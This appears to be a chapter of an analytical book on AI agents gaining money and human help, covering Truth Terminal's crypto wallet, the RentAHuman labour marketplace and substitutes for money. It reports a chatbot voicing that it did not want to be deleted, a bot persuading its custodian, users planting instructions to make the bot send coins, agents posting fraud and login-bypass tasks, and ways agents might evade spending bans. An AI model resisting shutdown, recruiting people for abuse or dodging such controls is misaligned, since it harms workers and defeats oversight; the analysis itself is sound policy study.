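Unlike Argentina's automated companies and the A-corp, which are still proposals, Truth Terminal is a working chatbot. A person has managed its money from the start. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it on X in 2024. About four months later, the cryptocurrency in its wallet was worth a million dollars on paper.

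### A chatbot, a grant and a coin

Ayrey began by letting two copies of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, talk to each other without supervision. In one conversation they made up a mock religion around an obscene picture from the early internet. He then fine-tuned (further trained) an open model, Llama 70B, on a small collection of his own conversations with Claude. According to Dodge's *Slop World*, Ayrey wanted a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model sounded like Ayrey as a rude, attention-seeking teenager.

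Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* says the bot joined X on 17 June 2024. The journalist Burt Helm writes that it had only a few dozen followers until Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began joking with it in public. Early in July the two discussed money. According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a small stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000.

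Even this gift may have needed Ayrey's help. An Argentine column, MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, claims that the bot answered Andreessen with an invented bitcoin address, and that Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post before the money was lost. The column gives no evidence, but language models often make up strings like this.

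The bot had also pitched Andreessen a coin of its own, which only people who interacted with it enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users responded by seeking out the bot, but that their interest gradually faded. It returned on 10 October 2024, when someone else anonymously launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a coin named after the bot's religion. Andreessen denied any connection with it. The bot endorsed the coin. When an X user invited it to post a wallet address, it did, and people sent it nearly two million GOAT.

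Fans and scammers then made thousands of other coins in the bot's honour and sent it some of them. Many of these gifts were more like advertising fees than donations, because the senders hoped that the bot's attention would raise the price. Dodge reports that this worked for Fartcoin, a token inspired by the bot's posts, whose total value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

### What the wallet was worth

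The published values differ widely, mostly because the prices of the coins did.

| Date | Holding | Value on paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.866 bitcoin | just over $50,000 | Ettinger |
| 15 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT and some other coins | about $656,000 | Arkham |
| The same week | The wallet on one evening | just under $500,000 | Ettinger |
| 20 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT at $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
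| 25 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT at about $0.70 | about $1.35 million | Lazar's price |
| January 2025 | More than 500 kinds of token | $43 million | Vasileva |

The first October figure comes from *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency wallets. The next two dated figures come from *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) by the philosopher Seth Lazar. Between 15 and 25 October, the number of GOAT in the wallet stayed the same while their value more than doubled, which required no change in the bot's skill.

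As with Spore.fun's coin, selling so many at once would have pushed the price down. Many small coins trade against a pool that holds some of the coin and some dollars, and sets the price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. If the pool holds N coins and D dollars, a person who sells n coins receives, before fees,

proceeds = D × n/(N + n).

Suppose the pool holds 1 million coins and $100,000, so that a coin costs 10 cents. A wallet with 9 million coins is worth $900,000 on paper. Selling them all brings in $100,000 × 9/10, or $90,000, which is a tenth of the paper value. The sale also cuts the price to a tenth of a cent, so everyone else's coins lose 99% of their value.

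Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that nobody could readily sell Truth Terminal's donated tokens without in effect killing the projects behind them. More than $25 million of the $43 million was in a single token, BORI, of which the bot held 90,000.

Much less money had actually come in. Some of it was Andreessen's bitcoin. The only large sale in these reports was on 21 January 2025, when an anonymous buyer privately bought 15 million Fartcoin and promised not to resell in a way that would move the market. Vasileva gives a price of $1.45 two days later, at which those coins would have been worth about $21.8 million. But none of the reports gives the sale price, and a buyer who accepts limits on reselling usually wants a discount. The bot kept another $7.4 million worth of Fartcoin.

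MDZ says the AI has won $66 million and "cannot spend a cent". The bot can't spend anything by itself, but people have spent money on its behalf. The same column reports that the first expense from Andreessen's grant was $1,000, paid to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

### The wallet and the foundation

According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said in October 2024 that he managed the bot's wallet, would transfer it to a trust or something similar, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for decisions. Until then the bot could move money only through him. Lazar notes that this helped protect the bot's coins. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them coins by planting instructions in their messages, but these could work only if they also fooled Ayrey.

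People are vulnerable in other ways, though. Dodge reports that an Australian hacked Ayrey, cheated people out of money and lost it in online casinos.

The arrangement also left Ayrey with the legal burden. Pandey (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review concluded he was responsible for the wallet, the bot's intellectual property and its management. Vasileva adds that his lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving him a huge tax bill. This was a serious worry because a person taxed on the paper value of coins that nobody will buy might owe more than the coins could bring in.

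In January 2025 he announced a foundation, which is usually a legal person that holds assets for a stated purpose and has no shareholders. Like Bayern's company without members, it has no owner, but people run it, whereas Bayern wanted software to run the company. Dodge describes the foundation as allowing the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, but the foundation itself would make the contracts, and the custodians could presumably refuse to sign.

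ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the foundation is meant to protect the bot from outside interference and help it pursue its current aims. The foundation can hire staff, make grants and buy equipment such as graphics processors. Ayrey called it a short-term solution on the way to an autonomous entity.

Ayrey and a finance committee discussed the assets early in January and then accepted the anonymous offer for the Fartcoin. ChainCatcher does not name the committee's members or say who appoints them. It is hard to call this process transparent, though announcing a sale of this size in advance might have crashed the price. Ayrey planned for a council to take over permanently, but it is unclear whether one has, or whether the foundation ever bought the processors.

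The only purchase ChainCatcher reports is of more GOAT, paid for with part of the proceeds from Fartcoin. Vasileva puts the bot's holding at about 0.5 per cent of all GOAT and says the plan was to keep it in honour of the coin's community. The foundation's purchases created a conflict of interest for Ayrey, who had said in October that he owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 at the time. If he still owned them in January, the purchases would have supported the price of his own coins. The bot's money also went into an asset whose value depends on the bot's popularity, so a loss of interest in the bot would reduce both its savings and its income.

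### Who persuaded whom

Ayrey describes himself as acting for the model, not as the owner of a tool that made some money. He told Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, that its humour and stickiness had "persuaded me" to act on its behalf (Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). In an October 2024 post, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he had similarly written about a misaligned language model that persuades a human. When he first switched the model on, it generated messages saying that it did not want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. Some of its messages were so personal that he expected to lose a week's sleep.

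If this is accurate, the model recruited the person who mattered most to it before it had any money. But the model had learned from Ayrey's conversations, and he told Agnew that people who talk to chatbots often don't realise they are talking to "a mirror of sorts". A model trained on one man's jokes would naturally appeal to him, but another operator might have found it tiresome and shut it down. In the terms of the breeder's equation, a copy would inherit the model's style but not its maker, so success with Ayrey is weak evidence of how well the trait would spread.

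The bot also asked Andreessen for a stipend for its creator, and Dodge reports that it later offered repeatedly to give Ayrey all its coins. Whatever prompted this, an agent that shares its income with its custodian gives him a reason to keep it running.

Ayrey is also an unreliable witness on this point, because the story is better if the chatbot seems to have a will of its own. He reads its posts before the public does, and he told Agnew that he selects among the model's possible continuations and steers towards the novel ones. Lazar reports that he also filters out racism and chooses which posts it replies to. Blockworks says that he approves the posts and guesses that he nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Ayrey maintains that the model wrote every post itself, and he says he has deleted only two. The model could have written every post even if he selected them, but publishing only the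 funniest of ten drafts would make the account look much wittier than the model is.

The bot became rich mostly through other people's actions. Andreessen's attention brought the first crowd. A stranger made GOAT, and Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular jokes and promote coins based on them. A critic quoted by Ettinger wrote that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone" and that unrelated people had turned its coached remarks into a joke. The critic also pointed out that the wallet held gifts, not profits from trading Andreessen's money.

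The critic is probably right about planning. The bot had asked for a coin, but Ayrey had also hinted in August that he might do something similar, and neither is known to have made GOAT. Selection doesn't require planning, however. The posts attracted people who gave the bot coins, and a duller bot would have attracted fewer. If a person buys a chatbot a computer, it benefits equally whether they sincerely obey it or only pretend to. Dodge, who is friendly to Ayrey, says Ayrey is "at least committed to the bit" of treating the bot as sovereign, and that commitment led to a real foundation with assets.

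GOAT's price plummeted when somebody took a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts as proof that a person was writing them, but it later recovered. Buyers evidently valued the coin partly because they believed an AI was behind the account. Andreessen helped to spread that belief. The page for a podcast episode with his business partner, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, describes the bot as autonomous and as producing its posts independently.

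Ayrey did not always act to increase the bot's wealth. Traders kept asking it to mention their coins, and it once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bath with a microwave. In response, Ayrey added a filter that reduced its dealings with cryptocurrency. This probably reduced its income from gifts, but he was more interested in his new research lab, Upward Spiral, which tries to teach models socially useful values by training them on suitable stories. A custodian with interests besides the AI's wealth can considerably weaken selection by wealth.

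### What a ban would have changed

A law that only barred AI systems from owning property would have changed almost nothing here. Truth Terminal earned money through recruiting, but people sent their gifts to a wallet that Ayrey managed and was already legally responsible for. The attribution clause in Ohio's House Bill 469 would have led to the same result as Ayrey's own review. Ohio would also have had trouble enforcing its law against Ayrey in New Zealand.

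The ban would have more effect on Ayrey's next plan. Pandey quotes him as aiming to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity" in 2025. If no AI could hold title, the custodians would have to stay. They could keep refusing payments, which protects the public, and the bot's prospects would still depend on how well it got along with them.

Suppose instead that a stricter law stopped Ayrey and the foundation from spending any of the gifts on the bot. In the opening model, such a law cuts the agent's resources from 16 units to the 4 that its deployer supplies, and recruiting skill no longer earns anything. That calculation assumes that the deployer pays regardless, but Ayrey says he works for the bot because it won him over. Let his support also grow with recruiting skill, at one unit for each unit of h. Then

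W = h + 3h before the ban, and W = h after it.

With h = 4, the ban still cuts resources from 16 to 4. An extra unit of recruiting skill brings in 1 unit instead of 4. Selection on recruiting, which is this return divided by total resources, stays at 0.25 (4/16 before the ban and 1/4 after). The law would make the bot much poorer, but recruiting skill would be as much of an advantage over other bots in the same position. Ayrey's support does not depend only on this skill, since he also gained a research project and some coins. In his case, selection would fall somewhat.

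Admirers could also have given to Ayrey instead of the bot, and many already had. His 1.25 million GOAT were gifts too, and they made up about 39 per cent of what the two wallets held in October. He had given some other GOAT he received to friends and AI researchers. If gifts to the bot had been banned, a person who wanted its attention could have sent everything to Ayrey, who chose which posts it answered.

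Ayrey also could not have refused the coins, because anyone can send tokens to a public wallet address without the owner's consent. A law could at most require him to destroy them or hand them over. This would be easier to enforce against him than against most nominees, because he is a public figure and anyone can see the wallet's transactions. An anonymous custodian with a less famous bot would be harder to find.

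Speculators could still profit under all these rules. Most people who promoted the bot's coins hoped to sell them for more and did not care who owned Truth Terminal's wallet. Users sought out the bot in July, when it talked of launching a coin, lost interest when none appeared, and came back in October when there was one to buy. A ban on paid coin promotion, whether a person or a program writes the posts, would have deprived the bot of more helpers than a rule about AI property.

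## RentAHuman: a marketplace where software hires people

People helped Truth Terminal because they liked its jokes or hoped to profit from its coins. An agent with money could also pay people to help. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. AI agents can use the website to hire strangers, who need not like the agent or even know that it is an AI.

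### From listing to payment

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how the marketplace works. A developer connects an agent to the site through the site's programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The agent can then search people's profiles by location and hourly rate, and write to one of them directly. If nobody stands out, it posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and chooses among the people who apply.

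The site holds the payment in escrow during the work. The worker sends proof, usually a photograph with a time stamp or location, and the agent checks it and releases the money. The site keeps a share and also sells workers a verified account for $9.99 a month.

Because of the escrow, the worker must trust the site but not the agent. In theory, an agent that hires this way needs no reputation or admirers. The first tasks were small. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions collecting a parcel from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it.

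### A study of 303 listings

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how the poster connected. People or programs posted 204 listings through the ordinary website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two groups programmatic, a total of 99 listings or 32.7 per cent.

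Mehta and Deshkumar describe 32.7 per cent as a lower bound, because software can also operate a web browser. It is a lower bound on automated posting, but not on posting by AI agents that decided for themselves to hire someone, since a person can write a short script or tell a chatbot what to post. They accept this and look for further signs of automation. Among programmatic listings, 42 per cent of consecutive posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 per cent on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, one of which was "Claude". Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person would be less likely to make.

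These signs are good evidence of software, but a person's script would leave most of them too. A few listings look more like an agent's own idea. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body". An account named after a coding assistant posted seven software and design tasks, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about a million dollars each. This median combines prices for whole jobs with hourly rates, which applied to 13.5 per cent of listings. More than a third of the prices were under $10. The $25 median is for listings of all kinds, although the paper's summary gives it as the price of abusive tasks. In four of the six kinds of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar identify, the median was $13 or less.

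Those six kinds are account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places and people, fake engagement on social media, getting around login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. Two coders read every listing separately and marked whether it was relevant to security. Mehta and Deshkumar measure how well the coders agreed with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

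kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

They report a kappa of 0.86, and 0.81 for sorting the abusive listings into kinds. The first figure doesn't fit the 24 disagreements they also report, which leave agreement on 92 per cent of the listings. If each coder marked about 17 per cent of the listings, they would agree on about 72 per cent by chance, and kappa would be about 0.7. No other share would raise it to 0.86. A kappa of 0.7 is still respectable, but the category was broad. Its largest kind, information gathering, has 12 listings, and seven of them were requests to phone a public library and report its opening hours.

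Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, one of which flags listings that move contact or payment off the site. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2 per cent), with one false alarm. This test favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings and confirmed two borderline listings as abusive only after the rules had flagged them. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially if posters reworded their requests.

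### How many people got work

The paper gives conflicting figures on this. Each listing offers a number of places, sometimes hundreds, but at one point Mehta and Deshkumar calculate a fill rate of 97.4 per cent by dividing filled places by listings.

| Quantity | Figures in the paper | What can be relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Places filled | 295 of 12,049, which is 2.4 per cent; elsewhere 0.8 per cent | Under 3 per cent |
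| Listings at least partly filled | 97.4 per cent; but only 85 were assigned, completed or partly filled | 28 per cent at most |
| Applications | 50,953; elsewhere 29,953 | About 30,000, the sum of the three channels |
| Abusive listings | 35 when sorted by kind; 51 caught by the rules | Somewhere between a tenth and a sixth |

On any of these figures, at least 100 people applied for each place filled. The "completed" label may mean little, since 35 of the 37 listings marked this way showed no place filled.

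The 12,049 places match the "total bounties" figure on the site's home page that day, so the site was probably counting places as tasks. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* reported nearly 11,000 tasks in February, and Becher compared 11,300 tasks with more than 590,000 workers in March. If those figures also counted places, there were only a few hundred separate tasks.

The sample covers one day, less than three weeks after the launch, and 57 per cent of the listings dated from 5 to 9 February, when publicity peaked. But reporters who tried the site in its first weeks found much the same. Reece Rogers of WIRED offered to work for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he then applied for tasks himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a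 start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but they weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had been advertising for AI companies. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that 30 people applied to collect a parcel for $40, but the job was still not done.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. It is a blog post by a company that sells AI tools and contrasts itself with RentAHuman. A researcher, Christopher Helm, found the site's internal data unprotected and downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Tani told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. The zeros don't prove that nobody found work, because the site may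 never have updated its booking counter, but no independent evidence supports Tani's number either.

### What became of the site

RentAHuman survived the bad publicity. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, took the company into its spring 2026 programme, and its page *RentAHuman* lists the company as active with a team of three. The company says it collects data for AI and robotics firms, and it describes an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI.

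Liteplo claims there that the site had $20,000 in recurring monthly revenue within two weeks. Becher reports that hirers pay no subscription, so if the claim is right, much of that money may have come from workers. About 2,000 verified accounts would bring in that amount. Workers may then have been a steadier source of income for the site than the agents meant to hire them.

In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) still described a service that agents use to find people for short tasks. By December, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, targeted human customers at least as much. It offered advertising signs on busy corners, comparisons of designs, data collection and user testing. A customer could choose a worker or "let your AI agent make the match". The site claimed more than 787,000 profiles, only about 11,000 more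 than in July, although it had once claimed 145,000 new workers in a day.

### Who is the employer?

Workers on the site had little chance of knowing whether an AI had hired them. Each listing had a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones. Posters could change their names at will. The descriptions covered only the immediate task, so a worker who phoned the library could not know who wanted the answer or why.

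People could also pose as AI on the site. Its best-known AI employer was Memeothy, a bot already famous for supposedly founding a religion on another website. *Die Zeit*'s reporter wrote to it through RentAHuman and waited more than a week for replies, which read as though a person had written them.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site show workers how each listing was submitted, which would be easy because its servers already record this. But a worker who hasn't been paid needs to know whom to sue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that the other party to the contract could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the site itself, but not the agent.

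This limits how well penalties on intermediaries could work. California could threaten to punish people who conspired to hold land for immigrant farmers, because they knew whom they were helping. A person who delivers flowers for a job poster labelled "human" hasn't knowingly helped an AI system, so a penalty would either not apply to them or punish them unfairly.

### Whose account pays

An agent can hire people with money it doesn't own. According to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer that connected it. Its principal, the person or firm it is supposed to act for, has the account. Suppose a developer puts $500 on a card and lets an agent spend it. At $25 a task, the agent can hire 20 people, ignoring the site's share. A law against AI ownership wouldn't change that, because the $500 belongs to the developer. Ohio's House Bill 469, on its more plausible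 reading, would have this result.

A law against AI spending would cut the number to zero, unless the developer approved each payment. The site would be a natural place to enforce the law. It paid workers in cryptocurrency at launch, but by July the lawyer found that payments ran through cards and bank transfers, which ordinarily require an account in the name of a person or company. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, the site showed a message that tasks were not available there. If it can exclude a whole country at registration, it could also refuse payments that no person has approved.

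Some agents would still get around a spending ban. Two-thirds of the listings came through the ordinary website, where an agent that operates a browser looks like a person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that agents can also hire through general freelance sites such as Upwork. And a developer could approve all 20 payments without reading them. The ban would at least make the developer act on each payment, which would be tedious if an agent hired thousands of people.

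### Paid helpers and persuaded ones

People who work for pay stop when the money stops. Rogers had no reason to keep looking for flyers once it was clear that he wouldn't earn anything. People whom an AI system has won over may continue without pay, or even spend their own money. For example, users have spread the chatbot characters called spiral personas for free.

Paying people also takes less skill than persuading them. Any agent with $25 can post the same task as its rivals and get much the same help, so an open market for labour reduces the advantage of being persuasive. Suppose two agents each have $100 a week, enough to hire four people for one task each. One has also persuaded one volunteer to do a task a week, and the other has persuaded two. They get five and six tasks done, a difference of 20 per cent. If a law stops both from spending, they get one and two done, so the more persuasive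 agent gets twice as much done as its rival. This is the case of separate routes from the opening model.

However, hired strangers are a poor choice to hold assets for an AI agent. Someone paid $25 a week to look after $10,000 would need 400 weeks to earn what they could take at once. A ban on AI ownership alone would therefore make loyal people more valuable to agents but have little effect on the market for errands.

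Hired help is also easier to trace, because there is a listing, an account and a payment. Mehta and Deshkumar could study the site only because it kept such records. Three people who had publicly claimed that Memeothy hired them told *Die Zeit* that they had approached the bot themselves and made their arrangements in private messages on X. If they were telling the truth, the bot gained these helpers through its fame, not through the marketplace.

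A promise of pay can also get people to work, even if the pay never comes. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters do this systematically, because so many listings marked "completed" had no filled places. One trial is weak evidence, and posters may have closed listings for other reasons. Still, a ban on spending would stop agents from paying people but not from offering to. Agents that made convincing false offers would keep getting people to work for them until people learned to distrust them, while honest agents would have no pay to offer and would get no one.

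## Compute credits, reputation and barter in place of money

An agent that could not pay anyone might still have something to trade, such as computing time, a good rating, a useful file or help later. If one of these could replace money for most purposes, rich agents would lose little under a ban. If the substitutes worked only for agents that others liked or believed, the ban would instead help agents that are good at recruiting.

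### What a substitute has to do

People use money to pay, to quote prices and to save. A substitute can do all three only if others accept it, it keeps its value, and holders can divide it into small amounts and transfer it.

Without such a substitute, agents would have to barter, and each side must want what the other offers. Suppose agents offer 20 services, all equally common, and each agent sells one and needs one of the others. An agent with money has to find a seller of the service it needs, which means contacting about 20 agents on average. An agent that barters has to find a seller that also wants its own service, which means contacting about 380 (20 × 19). A person would give up before then, but at a tenth of a cent per message, a program would spend 38 cents on the longer search, compared with 2 cents on the shorter one.

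Agents have a different difficulty with barter. Two copies of the same language model can do the same things, so neither has much reason to trade for the other's work. They may have access to different things, though, and most of the possible substitutes for money are forms of access.

| Candidate | Who accepts it | Does it keep? | Does it divide? | Can the holder pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
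| Ordinary compute credits | The company that issued them | Usually for a year | Yes | Providers forbid it |
| Tradable compute tokens | Anyone who can use or resell them | While the issuer honours them | Yes | Yes |
| Reputation scores | Those who trust the rating system | Until bad ratings arrive | No | Sometimes, along with the identity |
| Data | Those who need that file | Until it is out of date | Partly | Yes, but the seller keeps a copy |
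| Access to accounts | Those who need that service | Until the owner changes the password | Poorly | Yes, but the lender can still log in |
| Favours owed by other agents | The agent that owes them | While that agent runs and remembers | Poorly | Rarely |

Data and passwords make poor money because sharing them doesn't use them up. An agent that sells a customer list can sell it again the next day, and so can the buyer. Favours are unreliable as payment because no court will enforce their return, and an agent's owner may switch it off before that happens.

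### Cigarettes in a prison camp

A substitute for money can catch on despite serious faults. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes how prisoners in Italy and Germany came to use cigarettes as currency without planning to. They received similar Red Cross parcels but had different tastes, so they began to swap. By the time they reached a permanent camp, they were quoting prices in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted. Washing a garment cost two cigarettes, a cup of coffee two and a good pastel portrait thirty. German marks bought so little in the canteen that they circulated only as payment for gambling debts.

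Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and a convenient size. Their main fault as money was that people smoked them. The Red Cross normally issued 25 or 50 a week to each man, and when deliveries stopped, stocks ran out, prices fell and trade went back towards barter. Non-smokers and light smokers with reserves fared best. Compute credits would have the same fault, because an agent uses them up by running. In a shortage, agents that used little compute would do best, much as the fee per token in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market favoured agents that wrote little.

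The camp also tried paper money. Its shop and restaurant issued a note, the Bully Mark, and backed each one with food. At first a note was worth one cigarette. Then the Red Cross halved its supplies in August 1944, and the shop filled up with food that the restaurant couldn't use. The note fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then lower, and soon nobody outside the restaurant wanted it. Holders eventually got full value, but in coffee or prunes. A credit that works at only one AI company has the same weakness, since it is worth only as much as that company's services are to the holder.

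Prisoners also used their currency to bribe guards. A few cigarettes would always persuade a sentry to let one or two men visit another compound, and part of the restaurant's profits went on bribing Germans to supply theatre make-up. Cigarettes worked on the sentries because they smoked. An agent's substitute currency would also buy human help if people wanted it, and many people already pay for AI.

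### Fish and stamps

The prisoners of war turned to cigarettes because official money was useless to them. American federal prisons forbid inmates to have cash. *Mackerel Economics in Prison Leads to Appreciation for Oily Fillets* (Scheck, 2008) reported that inmates paid one another in packs of cigarettes until the prisons banned smoking in about 2004. They then moved to mackerel, as Kane's account of regulation would predict. A can or pouch cost about $1 at the prison shop, and an inmate barber expected two as a tip. Few people wanted to eat the fish, so the currency was not used up as cigarettes had been. One importer sold the prison shops more than $1 million of mackerel in a year, although it had failed to interest even discount stores outside.

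Newser's *SBF Is Using Fish as Currency in Prison* put a pouch of fish at $1.30 in a Brooklyn jail in 2023, up from $1 in 2020. Inmates also use stamps as currency. The Prison Journalism Project (2022) valued an old or cancelled stamp at 35 cents and described inmates washing off postmarks to reuse stamps.

The prisons limited this trade but didn't end it. Guards restricted how much an inmate could stockpile, and inmates caught bartering could be sent to an isolation cell. Some inmates still resold shop goods for mackerel out of their lockers, and one had so much stock that he rented half of another man's locker. Mackerel was also worth very little outside, so inmates nearing release gave it away or bartered it. A prisoner could instead mail stamps home, where his family could turn them into dollars, according to Shrem in *MackerelCoin & My Socioeconomic Observations from Prison*.

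An AI agent needs savings to pay for copies of itself. If a substitute for money worked for small purchases but was hard to save, a ban on AI owning assets would therefore still largely work, even if agents traded in the substitute every day.

### Credits from AI companies

Most large AI companies let customers buy credits in advance to use their models. Qu and colleagues count these credits among the resources that could sustain an agent. An agent that received credits directly could meet much of its break-even condition without money.

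The companies' terms make the credits a poor substitute for money. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated in January 2026, forbid transfers, state that credits are not anyone's property and normally cancel them after a year. A customer who tries to sell them can lose both the credits and the account. OpenAI also caps each account's balance according to its usage and payment history. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) forbid transfers too, and the credits expire when the customer closes the account. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, voids promotional credits that a customer sells, though it allows sharing within one organisation.

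These rules leave the issuer in control. It can stop an agent and freeze its savings by suspending its account, whereas an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could take its money to another provider. But an agent can trade with credits without transferring them. It can run another agent's prompt on its own account and send back the answer in return for a file or a favour, which would be harder to detect than a sale of credits.

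Anthropic's terms for promotional offers already provide for usage credit when someone refers a person who becomes a paid subscriber. The credit goes to the referrer's account. The limit is normally one offer per account, but an assistant that persuaded its user to sign up a friend would still bring in computing for the account it runs on.

The main exception to the rule against transfers is DIEM, a token that holders can sell. It comes from Venice, a company that sells access to AI models. Venice's *VVV & DIEM* explains that each DIEM token a holder locks up pays for a dollar's worth of model use every day while it stays locked. An agent whose wallet holds enough of Venice's other token, VVV, can also create its own access key.

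FX Empire's *Diem (DIEM) Profile & Statistics* listed one DIEM at $1,581 on 10 May 2026, so a buyer would need more than four years of daily use to recover the price. An agent that uses a dollar of computing an hour would need 24 tokens, costing about $38,000. The $114,072 that Spore.fun's original agent held in 2025 would have bought 72 tokens at that price, enough to run three such agents indefinitely. But the tokens' total market value of $61.3 million implies that only about 38,800 existed, and together they covered about $39,000 of model use a day. Venice could also reduce what a token buys by raising the prices of its models.

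Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property, including digital assets, so an AI system could not own DIEM. The ban would have little effect on OpenAI's credits, which are not property under the company's own terms. To the extent that courts can enforce it against someone holding a cryptographic key, such a ban would leave agents with the worse of the two substitutes for money.

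### Reputation as collateral

Reputation might work better than credits because no company issues it. Xu (2026) proposes in *The Agent Economy* that agents without assets use "reputation capital" as collateral. Each job would add to an agent's public competence score. The agent could pledge this score when it borrowed, and defaulting would damage it.

A good score protects a lender only if it is expensive to replace. A lender who advances $100 has some protection if losing the score would cost the agent more than $100 in money or future work, but almost none if the agent can get a new score for a few cents.

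The most detailed evidence on the cost of a reputation score comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes three public registries, one each for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registry entry on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May.

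| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers who appear to act in concert | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

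Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a working service. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can use a second wallet to do so. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one top rating raises the typical rated agent's score above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it, and that more than 98 per cent of feedback records include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. It describes the reviewers only as participants in "candidate" campaigns, because the evidence is that their wallets got their first money from the same source. Even if many of them are innocent, a lender who relied on these scores could safely lend only about five cents.

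Reputation in this registry can also be bought. In the 2025 draft, a tradable identity was only a possible later step, but in the deployed version each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Clients attach feedback to the identity, so a buyer also gets that record. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes such changes of ownership. A rich agent, or its owner, could therefore buy a reputation the agent did not earn. Courts cannot freeze a reputation as they can a bank account, but a rival can ruin one in this registry for a few cents.

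*AgentValve* proposes a sturdier system, in which agents state how much they would risk on others they trust. Suppose honest agents are willing to risk 50 units in total on a group of newcomers. If the group's owner adds a thousand fake members that all praise one another, the limit is still 50, because no honest agent trusts the fakes. The owner can raise the limit only by winning over more honest agents, through reliable work or persuasive messages, so preventing forgery would make persuasion more valuable.

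### Turning standing into resources

Agents can also earn an informal reputation on social sites such as Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and vote on one another's posts. The bot Memeothy was famous there before it appeared on RentAHuman. Votes on a forum don't pay for a server, but Memeothy's fame was useful because it reached people as well as other agents.

Reputation turned into money most clearly for Truth Terminal, whose posts attracted gifts of coins, and for Spore.fun's original agent, whose coin paid for its server. Both depended on a human audience. Admiration from a thousand other agents would be worth less to a chatbot than admiration from one rich person such as Marc Andreessen, unless those agents controlled resources of their own, which a ban would make less likely.

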